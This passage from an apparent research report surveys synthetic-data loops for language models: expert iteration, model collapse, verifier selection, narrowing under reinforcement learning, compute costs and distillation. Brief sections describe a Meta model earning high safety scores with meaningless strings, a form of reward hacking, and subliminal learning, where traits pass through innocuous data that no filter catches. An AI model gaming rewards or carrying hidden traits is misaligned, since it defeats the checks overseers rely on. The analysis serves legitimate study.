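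The difference was also clear in a larger comparison that included OpenCodeReasoning, a collection based on real competition problems. The student in each case was the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder model.

| Training data | All test problems | Hard test problems |
|---|---|---|
| 28,000 real problems, about 26 solutions each | 53.6% | 21.8% |
| 25,000 synthetic problems, 8 solutions each | 52.5% | 27.7% |
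| 200,000 synthetic problems, 1 solution each | 60.3% | 37.8% |

The last two rows use the same number of solutions, so the gain of about eight points overall and ten on hard problems comes from spreading them over eight times as many problems. A second solution to the same problem mostly repeats the information in the first, while a new problem may require a different algorithm. For expert iteration, this suggests keeping only a few successful traces per problem and putting the remaining effort into finding new problems.

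X-Coder's student model learned from stronger teachers, so it is not an example of a self-improving loop. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the problems, starting from features that GPT-4o had extracted from 10,000 existing pieces of competition code, and DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen model wrote the solutions. Wu and colleagues then discarded the 36.9% of problems on which GPT-5 failed every attempt, because these were probably ambiguous or incomplete. A laboratory working on its best model has no stronger solver to use as a filter, so it can't easily tell badly written problems from the ones it most needs, which are those just beyond its model's ability.

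### Self-play without any pre-training

Absolute Zero and SPICE both start with a model pretrained on a large part of the internet. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with two small networks, a generator and a learner, whose parameters are random. The generator writes programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. Running a program produces a sequence of bytes, and the learner trains to predict each byte from those before it. Every program runs without error, so the generator can't waste attempts on faulty syntax.

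The difficult part was designing the generator's reward. Cowsik and colleagues give a high reward to a sequence that would cause a large change in the learner's parameters along the direction in which the parameters have moved over the second half of training so far. A sequence that the learner already predicts well earns little because it would cause almost no change. Random bytes also earn little because they push the parameters in unrelated directions. If the reward were based on how hard a sequence is to predict, the generator would learn to produce random bytes, which stay hard to predict forever and teach the learner nothing.

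The learner never trained on natural data, yet it became better at predicting text, images, speech, melodies and DNA. Its loss on each followed

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is compute, E is a floor that more compute doesn't lower, and A and α are constants for each kind of data. The exponents α were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. That is a statement about the rate of improvement and not about the level reached, since E can be much higher for a model that has never seen the data.

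Training on random programs in the same language led to much slower progress, so the choice of programs mattered. By round 512, the generator had found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. A search through 164 million random programs found none of these. New learners did better when they trained on the output of later generators, which suggests that the data kept improving. The trained learners could pick up simple rules from examples in their input, such as reversing a string or adding numbers.

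These networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the model in the SPICE experiments. They are far from being useful language models, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at larger sizes. For text and code, sequences from a hand-designed artificial grammar worked better than self-play. Cowsik and colleagues used results on natural text and DNA to choose training settings such as the learning rate, so natural data had a small indirect influence.

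They explain their results by separating two things that a model learns from data. One is universal structure, such as copying, recursion and hierarchy, which appears in many kinds of data. The other is contingent information, such as the vocabulary of English or the date of a battle. They write the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D_c the amount of contingent information and D_u the amount of universal structure in the training data, and the other letters are constants specific to this formula. Self-play can increase D_u for as long as there is compute to run it, but D_c doesn't change, so the third term remains as a permanent addition to the loss.

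Cowsik and colleagues say that their method can't replace natural data, because facts about a particular world have to come from interaction with it. They suggest starting self-play from a model already trained on natural text, but all of their own runs started from random parameters.

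## How repeated training on model output degrades a model

A data loop can lose information as well as gain it. Each model reproduces its training data imperfectly, and a successor trained on its output learns those imperfections too. Over many generations, this can cause a growing loss of quality and variety, called model collapse. The simplest example is a program that repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples drawn from its previous fit.

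### Refitting a bell curve to its own samples

A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a mean μ, where its centre lies, and a variance σ², which measures how widely its values spread. In each generation, the program draws n samples from the current curve and fits a new curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those samples most probable:

μ_{t+1} = (1/n) Σ x_i and σ²_{t+1} = (1/n) Σ (x_i − μ_{t+1})²

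The new mean lies at the centre of the samples, so it is closer to them overall than the old mean was. Distances measured from it are slightly too small, and the expected variance shrinks:

E[σ²_t] = (1 − 1/n)^t · σ²_0

With n = 100, the expected variance falls by 1% in each generation, so about 37% remains on average after 100 generations. The median is only about 13%, because a few runs with unusually wide samples raise the average. The mean also drifts by about one original standard deviation in the long run, so the distribution ends up as a narrow spike in a somewhat arbitrary place.

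Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to make the variance estimate right on average, but the spread still almost always disappears eventually. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves the variance at 99% of where it started. With n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its original variance after 100 generations.

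Rare items disappear first. Suppose the program samples n words and uses their frequencies as the new distribution. A word with a frequency of 1/n has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next sample, and if it is missing, no later generation can produce it. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) showed that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives k generations with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). Over 100 generations, this lower bound is nearly 100% for a word with 1,000 occurrences, but only about 10% for a word with ten. For the bell curve, the paper found that the time until the spread vanishes grows roughly in proportion to n.

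With sampling error alone, a model trained on trillions of tokens would collapse extremely slowly. But a neural network may also be unable to represent its data exactly, and training may not find the best parameters. In a toy experiment, *ForTIFAI* (2025) added random noise to the fitted mean and variance, and the curve collapsed much faster.

### The experiment in Nature

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the effect on Meta's OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more. They trained the next generation on these continuations and repeated the process up to generation nine.

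Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered OPT's perplexity on unseen Wikipedia text from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on model output, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data. But those models made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference.

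Even without original data, the later models predicted Wikipedia text much better than OPT did before fine-tuning. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the curves in a 2023 version of the paper. In those curves, perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

The generated text became less varied, as more of it was text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. But some of it was also text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repeated phrases didn't help, and perplexity doubled compared with the original.

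Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. Beam search removes variety in every generation, on top of the variety lost because samples are finite, so the experiment probably degraded the model more than ordinary sampling would have.

### Adding model output instead of replacing the data

The main reply was *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024). They pointed out that earlier experiments had mostly discarded the old data in each generation, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They pre-trained sequences of small models (9 to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a 470-million-token set of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset of the same size, which either replaced the previous data or was added to all the earlier data, including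 the original stories.

When new data replaced the old, the loss on held-out stories rose from generation to generation for every model, but when data accumulated, the loss stayed the same or fell. With replacement, models deteriorated faster when the text was sampled less randomly, which fits the concern about beam search.

The accumulating models also had more training data, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a control with all-synthetic sets of the same growing size. Those models still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping the original stories therefore helped, apart from the increase in data. However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these "real" stories, using a small child's vocabulary. A corpus with many rare facts and styles contains more that repeated training could erase.

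They explained the difference with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number y from d inputs. Each generation fits its parameters to T examples whose labels y contain random noise of variance σ², then generates new labels with fresh noise. If new data replace the old, the expected error after n generations is

error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) · n

If the data accumulate, the labels from generation i make up only 1/i of the data when they first enter. Their effect on the squared error shrinks by 1/i², so

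error = σ²d / (T − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the data are all synthetic and grow with each generation, the corresponding sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which rises slowly but without limit. The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Data replaced | All-synthetic data of growing size | Data accumulated |
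|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

*Context Collapse* (2026) gives a similar result for the bell curve. If all the data are synthetic, the variance collapses unless the data set grows faster than linearly.

Accumulation keeps the error in this model from growing without limit, but the error still ends up 64% higher than in the first generation, because unselected synthetic labels add noise and no information. In a separate test on images of faces, the error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

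### Why researchers still disagree about collapse

Six months later, *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reported that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues because the two groups define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it as error that keeps growing over generations. *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on the same number of purely real examples, and counts any lasting disadvantage as collapse, which would include the 64% in the regression example.

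Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, including growing error, vanishing variance, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data. They add that even Shumailov's proof for the bell curve mixes two of these definitions. In that proof, the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean drifts, not because the tails disappear.

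Holding the number of examples fixed is a fair test for someone who could collect more real text instead of using model output. It is less relevant for a laboratory that has already used the good text it can find, because its alternatives are to repeat old text or train on less.

In theory, accumulating data does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works for sufficiently well-behaved models, but also constructs models that collapse severely despite it. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) concludes that there should be considerably less generated data than original data. By contrast, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds conditions under which repeatedly fitting normal distributions remains stable even as the share of real data approaches zero. None of these results establishes which case applies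 to large language models.

### Selecting the output with a verifier

The experiments so far all trained on the previous model's unfiltered output, while expert iteration keeps only output that passes a check. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that such selection can prevent collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the effect of many rounds of selection with an imperfect verifier.

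They used linear regression again, with a verifier that accepts an example if it roughly agrees with the verifier's own belief θ_c about the true parameters θ*. Each round moves the model's estimate closer to θ_c. Leaving out random noise, the distance shrinks by some factor ρ below 1:

distance from θ_c after k rounds ≤ ρ^k · distance at the start

Suppose the true value is 10, the model's first estimate is 12, the verifier treats 9 as correct, and each round halves the estimate's distance from 9. The estimates are then 12, 10.5, 9.75, 9.38 and 9.19, approaching 9. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1. A laboratory that stopped after the second round would report success, although another round would make the model worse. A stricter verifier makes the estimates approach 9 faster but doesn't change that limit.

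Yi and colleagues tested this on a small image generator first trained on 500 handwritten digits. In each of 40 rounds, another network judged how real the generated digits looked, and they trained the generator on the top 10% for each digit. They measured quality by a distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. The generator reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of one trained on 60,000 real images, but it degraded severely when they skipped the selection.

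The best verifier had been trained on all 60,000 real images, so the process moved information from the verifier into the generator. With weaker verifiers, quality levelled off early or declined. This agrees with the earlier finding that language models that judge their own output stop improving within a few rounds.

In an experiment with text, a 135-million-parameter model summarised news articles over 15 rounds, and only the 12.5% of its summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones were kept. With this selection, the model's score rose and then levelled off. Without it, the score stayed near its initial value, possibly because the news articles were real in every round and only the summaries were synthetic. Expert iteration on fixed mathematics problems similarly keeps the problems unchanged while the model generates the solutions.

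### Synthetic shares in pre-training

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) measured how synthetic text affects ordinary pre-training. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model generated the synthetic text, which consisted of rephrased web pages and new textbook chapters.

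With a large data budget, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster than on web text, and training on textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. This may be because rephrasing keeps most of a page's content, while a textbook chapter written from a few keywords contains only information the generator already had.

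The size of the speed-up depends on the comparison. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web text, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which developers can also do by filtering. They also measured mainly prediction loss rather than task performance.

*Strong Model Collapse* found harm from as little as 1% synthetic data in a small GPT-2 model trained on children's stories. Kang and colleagues found no such effect for rephrased text, although their results for textbook-style text resembled the predicted decline. The best share of synthetic data varies with the kind of text and the size of the model.

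| Study | Model size | Synthetic text | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | web pages rephrased in a clear style | about 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | 0.2 to 1 billion | textbook chapters | under 5% in small runs, more in larger ones |
| *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) | 3 billion | documents synthesised without a stronger teacher | about 12.5% |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion | the same | about 25% |

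Kang and colleagues extrapolate from their results that a high share of synthetic data harms larger models more, but *Continually self-improving AI* found that the best share of synthetic data doubled with model size. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and results at three billion parameters don't settle the question for leading models.

Kang and colleagues found that text rephrased by an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was better for training than text rephrased by the three-billion version, but text from the 70-billion version was no better than the eight-billion model's, and in one style it was worse. If a better model doesn't produce better rephrasings, then having each model rephrase training text for the next leaves little room for repeated improvement. Solutions to hard problems are different, because a better model can solve problems that its predecessor could not.

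*It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained only on synthetic text, which beats the same model trained on web data by double digits, even after both have had post-training. Leaving out the reasoning traces lowered scores by up to ten points on some tests. The model's developers recommend generating the text from curated sources such as Wikipedia, so it still draws on human knowledge. A small model may also benefit more than a large one from text that leaves out most of the web's variety, since it couldn't have learned most of that variety anyway.

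All of these experiments are single rounds. They show that one generation of synthetic text can improve a model, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the resulting model generates the next batch.

### Which setting resembles real practice

Schaeffer and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that pre-training computation and data grow, filtering improves data quality, and synthetic text accumulates beside real text, so that the real share falls. Under these conditions, they expect models to lose some rare data, but they do not expect error to rise catastrophically or without limit. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation experiments, so their assessment is not independent. Still, the replacement experiments require deleting the archive of human text after training a model, which no laboratory does.

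*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) takes the usual approach. It rephrases each real document many times but keeps the originals, both in a separate stream and among the rephrasings. Olmo 3 was similarly pre-trained mostly on text from crawled sources, with reasoning traces added later.

The reassuring results therefore apply well to Ord's modest version of the loop, in which synthetic data extend a corpus once, but less well to repeated expert iteration, where each round may train only on new traces. A verifier filters out most traces with wrong answers, and restarting from the base model preserves what it learned from human text. But selecting traces this way can still reduce the variety of a model's solutions, even if every accepted trace is correct.

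### Reinforcement learning and the loss of variety

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely and other answers less likely, including some that would have solved problems the favoured approach can't. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested for this by comparing base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, at various values of k in pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many attempts. The study concludes that the trained models' reasoning paths were already present in the base models, and that training narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

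Both results can be true. For example, a base model might solve an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Training might then raise the success rate on the easy problem to 90% and lower it on the hard one to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average of both | Trained model, average of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 82% |
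| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate with one attempt, but it is behind at ten attempts and has caught up by 10,000. The number of attempts, k, can therefore determine which model looks more capable. Failing any finite number of attempts doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a success rate of one in a million will usually produce no successes in a thousand attempts.

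The choice of problems matters just as much. If the base model already solves nearly every problem on a test within 1,000 attempts, training has little room to expand the range of problems it can solve, but it can narrow that range. On tasks that the base model never solves, the trained model can only improve. Benchmarks of familiar mathematics are therefore more likely to show narrowing, while long tasks that require new habits are more likely to show expansion.

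Lucky guesses also favour the base model. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,000 attempts about 63% of the time. A base model's answers vary more, so it has more chances to be right by accident. Formal proofs and coding tasks with thorough tests largely avoid this, because a guess rarely passes.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts much of the original finding but disputes that it is a general limit. In standard training, a model learns nothing from problems on which every attempt fails, and these are the problems at the edge of its ability. The paper argues that a curriculum, which leads up to hard problems through more manageable ones, can move that edge. It tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, given the same large number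 of attempts.

STaR's addition experiment is an early example of the same effect, since GPT-J learned longer sums after it had become good at shorter ones. Longer training could also help if practice on solved problems raises the success rate on unsolved ones enough to produce a first correct trace. More steps on problems the model already solves would only sharpen its preferences. Ord and Epoch AI both accept that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do long tasks that they previously could not do in any number of attempts. The finding about base models is therefore good evidence for a common side effect of this training, but weak evidence that it can never add an ability.

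### What the next round's search loses

In the invented example, the trained model is clearly better for a user who asks a question once, but it may be worse for a data loop, which depends on rare successes. With 100 attempts at the hard problem, the base model has an 87% chance of producing at least one correct trace, and the trained model has a 10% chance. The next training set will therefore usually contain the easy problem but not the hard one, and training on it may lower the success rate on the hard problem further.

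AlphaGo Zero stopped improving when its network had little left to learn from its search, even though the search still found better moves. A language model that has lost variety has the opposite problem, because its search finds fewer new solutions to learn from. The model's usual score may hide this by continuing to rise for a while. Measuring pass@k on problems whose answers are hard to guess, with k set to the number of samples the search uses, would reveal the problem earlier.

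Some methods from earlier research reduce the loss of variety. Limiting the number of traces per problem keeps easy problems from dominating the data. Yi and colleagues prevented a similar imbalance by selecting the same share of every digit. Spreading the solutions over more problems helped in the X-Coder experiments, and DART found solutions that ordinary sampling had missed. A laboratory can also keep traces from earlier rounds, so that a solution stays in the data even if the current model can no longer find it. None of these experiments measured variety over many rounds, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

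### Errors that selection makes more common

A trace can pass the check and still contain bad reasoning. If a faulty method passes more often than a sound one, repeated selection makes the faulty method more common. Suppose a model uses a sound method in 80% of attempts and a shortcut in 20%. The sound method is right 60% of the time on any problem. The shortcut exploits a pattern in the training problems, so it is right 90% of the time on those problems but only 10% of the time elsewhere.

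Each round multiplies the ratio of shortcut to sound traces by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If each new model reproduces the accepted mixture, this increase compounds from round to round.

| Round | Attempts that use the shortcut | Correct on training problems | Correct on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 66% | 50% |
| 5 | 65% | 80% | 27% |
| 10 | 94% | 88% | 13% |

The developers would see steady progress on the training problems while the model got much worse at everything else. The verifier judged every final answer correctly but didn't check the method, and the loop amplified the effect of that omission. More attempts per problem wouldn't help, because they would add examples of both methods in the same ratio.

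Flaws in a reward work the same way. One of Meta's models learned to write meaningless strings that earned a high safety score. Those strings are easy to notice, but a model judge's mild preference for confident or long answers would be harder to detect, and its effect would grow with each round. Yi and colleagues' result is the general form of this problem, in which the model picks up the verifier's errors along with its correct judgments.

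The most direct protection is to test the model on problems from a different source, with a different verifier. In the invented example, the decline on other problems is already obvious after five rounds. If the new model starts from the previous one's parameters, removing the bad traces from the next batch isn't enough to correct the decline, because the parameters already contain the habit. When training restarts from the base model, as it did for STaR and DeepSeek, a habit can reach the next model only through the traces.

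### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reasoning traces may also carry information that a reader can't see. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up, in which researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, and may even answer with cat puns.

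Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Another group found it in a small Gemma model. If it also occurs with reasoning traces, a model could pass a trait it picked up in one round to its successor through correct solutions. Neither a verifier nor a filter for suspicious words would stop the transfer, because the data would contain nothing for either to reject.

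The 2026 follow-up attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If that is right, a laboratory that trains all of a model's parameters, as in pre-training, has much less reason to worry. But the evidence for this explanation comes from open models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA also explains the results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, where the effect was most reliable.

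## The cost and the gain of each further round

How far a data loop can go depends on what each round costs and what it adds. Search is usually the most expensive part because a laboratory pays for every attempt, including those the verifier rejects.

### Computation for one round

Generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations, where N is the number of active parameters (some designs use only part of the model for each token). Each of these parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, with about 2N to make the prediction and 4N to work out how to adjust the parameters.

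Suppose a laboratory wants a trillion tokens of checked reasoning from a model with 100 billion active parameters, and 5% of the generated tokens survive selection. The model has to generate 20 trillion tokens at 2 × 10¹¹ operations each, or 4 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Training a model of the same size once on the surviving trillion takes 6 × 10²³ operations, so generating the tokens takes nearly seven times as much compute as training on them. It also takes two thirds as much compute as pre-training a model of that size on ten trillion tokens.

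In general,

generation cost / training cost = N_teacher / (3 · y · E · N_student)

where y is the yield and E is the number of times that students train on each surviving token. If teacher and student are the same size and the student makes one pass through the data, the two costs are equal at a yield of one third. The table changes one thing at a time in the example.

| Change | Generation | Training | Ratio |
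|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²³ | 6.7 |
| Yield of 50% | 4 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²³ | 0.7 |
| Yield of 1% | 2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 33 |
| Teacher ten times as large | 4 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²³ | 67 |
| Four passes through the data | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 |
| Editing removes 80% of each accepted trace | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²³ | 33 |

Making every trace twice as long doubles both amounts of compute and leaves their ratio unchanged. But if failed attempts run longer than successful ones, the share of generated tokens that come from successful attempts is lower than the success rate. For a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts and writes twice as much when it fails, that share is only 5.3%.

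The count also leaves out some computation and chip time. Each new token takes slightly more computation as the text before it grows, and a verifier model of the same size that reads every attempt would double the computation needed for the search. Chips are also less efficient at generating text than at reading it, because the model generates one token at a time and the chip spends much of that time waiting for data from memory.

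Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) gives a more careful count of operations for a real data set, in which a 32-billion-parameter teacher wrote answers to 400,000 prompts for an eight-billion-parameter student. Writing the answers took 8.5 × 10²⁰ operations and training on them took 3.8 × 10²⁰, a ratio of 2.2. The formula gives 1.3 if every token is kept, so it is only a rough guide and may underestimate the ratio by a factor of about two.

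A larger teacher solves more problems per attempt but may solve fewer per unit of compute. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), an early study of expert iteration on formal proofs, found that larger models did better with one attempt, but that for a fixed amount of compute, taking more attempts from a smaller model often gave a better final result. Ord's formula for compute in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives another reason to keep the teacher small, since adding parameters increases the compute needed for both training and generation, while adding training text increases only the compute needed for training.

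Yield can also change between rounds. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a model to judge answers about images, using only data the model generated and filtered itself. The share of data that survived the filter rose from 19% to 43% by the fourth round. If the generating and trained models are the same size and training makes one pass over the data, that increase would reduce the compute for generation from 1.8 times the training compute to 0.8 times. A loop that moves on to harder problems loses this saving because its yield falls again.

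### Information per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord argues that learning from success and failure is inefficient for a more basic reason. He compares how much a model can learn from each token in pre-training and in reinforcement learning.

Identifying one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes around 16 bits. A model that already knows how common each token is needs about 11. Once pre-training is well under way, the model can predict the next token from context well enough that the token provides only about three bits of new information. As a check, Ord assumed that GPT-4 has about 10¹² parameters, which can store roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. This also gives about three bits per token.

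In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit per attempt, and it learns that much only when it succeeds about half the time. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for attempts of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 bits per token for the million-token attempts that Ord guesses long software tasks take. By this count, pre-training offers tens of thousands to millions of times as much information for a similar amount of computation.

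Ord points out that these figures are upper limits. A model may learn much less in either kind of training. A reward for partial success can contain more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Ord guesses that reinforcement learning makes a model much better at the tasks it practises but little better at others.

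A constant inefficiency would not explain why reinforcement learning needs such large multiples of compute for each further gain. If it needed 10,000 times as much compute to reach every level of performance, its curve would shift along a logarithmic compute axis but keep the same slope. The slope flattens only if the information per operation keeps falling, as it does when attempts get longer during training.

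*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that describes itself as speculative, accepts the count but disputes its importance. Reinforcement learning can improve a model noticeably in as few as ten training steps, which is practically impossible with pre-training. The post argues that nearly all the bits in pre-training concern wording that has little to do with completing a task, while the few bits in a reward all concern success. Those few bits are enough to improve a model that is already close to the desired behaviour, but are far too few to teach it a language. On this view, mid-training prepares a model for reinforcement learning by raising its success rate, so that its attempts produce informative rewards.

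### Whether writing down the successes recovers the loss

In expert iteration, the student trains on every token of a successful attempt. Whether this recovers the efficiency of pre-training depends on the source of the attempt.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time. On average it writes half a million tokens to get one correct trace. The model learns only log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, of new information from that trace, because it drew the tokens from its own distribution and selection only multiplied the probability of each correct trace by 50. At three bits per token, the full trace contains 30,000 bits, but the rest of them record random choices in sampling.

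Spread over 50 attempts, 5.6 bits is 0.11 bits per attempt. The verifier's verdicts contain 0.14 bits per attempt. The difference of 0.03 bits is what the model could have learned from the failures, which the filter discards. Turning the successes into text doesn't recover this information for the model that wrote them, and it loses a little more.

Training on the random choices can even harm the model. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unselected answers, its ability to follow instructions got worse at every practical learning rate. On average such data should leave the model unchanged, but each small batch differs by chance from the model's distribution and pushes the parameters slightly off course, and these errors accumulate. The 2026 blog post reports, without giving measurements, that repeated fine-tuning on a model's own successful traces works less well than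 reinforcement learning, as one would expect if most of the training signal is noise.

A different student has more to learn. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The student wrote its own answers, and for each token it received the score

log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)

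so that the teacher marked every step instead of only the final result. The student matched the teacher in fewer than ten steps. Because it could also use shorter answers and smaller batches, it needed about 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had taken.

In a variation, the researchers trained the student on 5,120 answers to a single calculus problem, and it still roughly matched its teacher on the 2024 AIME. The student can hardly have learned that much mathematics from one problem, so the information came from the teacher, which had obtained it through the earlier search.

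Distillation therefore spreads the compute used in a search over later uses. If a search takes 100 units of compute and each transfer takes one, the total is 101 units for a single student, but only 11 per student for ten. This helps a laboratory that trains a range of models or wants to carry old discoveries over to a new base model. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for the next discovery, because each round of a data loop needs solutions that the previous round didn't find, which requires a new search.

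Stored text and a live teacher also differ in how often the teacher must run. A laboratory can reuse stored traces for any number of students without running the teacher again. But as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, a student that trains on fixed text suffers from exposure bias. It sees only situations the teacher encountered, so it may never learn to recover from its own mistakes. A live teacher avoids this problem but has to score new answers for every student.

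In Thinking Machines Lab's main comparison, a student trained on answers to 400,000 prompts solved 60% of the 2024 AIME. Extrapolating the trend suggests that reaching 70% with more stored answers would have taken about two million prompts. With live marking, it took about 77,000. Live marking used nine times less compute if generating the stored answers isn't counted, and about 30 times less if it is. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher. Adding stored traces to pre-training thus reuses a search with little extra compute, but it is not the most efficient way to transfer what the search found.

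### A simple model of successive rounds

Let G_k be the gain from amplification in round k, measured in orders of magnitude of training compute, and let r_k be the fraction of it that distillation keeps. The model's total gain after n rounds is

r₁G₁ + r₂G₂ + … + r_nG_n

Under Ord's 0.7 rule, giving the teacher 100 times as much test-time compute is equivalent to increasing its training compute by 1.4 orders of magnitude. If the student keeps half of that gain, the first round adds 0.7 orders of magnitude, or five times as much training compute. These starting numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a leading language model. The table shows the total gain under three assumptions about later rounds.

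| Rounds | Every round adds 0.7 | Round k adds 0.7/k | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 21 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Constant gains add seven orders of magnitude in ten rounds, while gains that halve each round never total more than 1.4 orders of magnitude. If gains shrink as 1/k, their total has no upper limit but soon grows very slowly. After three rounds, this pattern is almost impossible to tell apart from halving, so three rounds of results aren't enough to tell whether a loop is approaching a ceiling.

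The loop stops if either G_k or r_k falls to zero. G_k reaches zero when the search finds nothing new or the verifier can no longer recognise improvements, and r_k reaches zero when the student can't learn what the search found. Gains that shrink by a fixed percentage each round also lead to a ceiling, although it can be high. If each gain were 90% of the last, the limit would be 7.0.

Steady growth requires new problems of the right difficulty in every round, a verifier that remains reliable on them, and a student that keeps the same fraction. A round that adds 0.7 orders of magnitude multiplies effective training compute by five. If each round costs more than five times as much as the last, because students have to be larger or yields fall, the laboratory will eventually do better by scaling up ordinary training, if it has enough text.

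The loop accelerates only if later rounds add more than earlier ones or take less time. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes how a model's progress might lead to further progress. The student learns from a teacher whose parameters are a running average of the student's own, so an improvement in the student gradually reaches the teacher. A better teacher then marks the student's tokens more accurately, writes better problems and lets fewer wrong answers into the training data. Each round also starts with new problems that don't duplicate earlier ones.

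The averaging is meant to let through only lasting improvements, but it would also let through a lasting error, which would then affect the marking, the problems and the filter at once. The paper explains how gains could compound, but measurements are needed to establish whether they do.

### Measurements over several rounds

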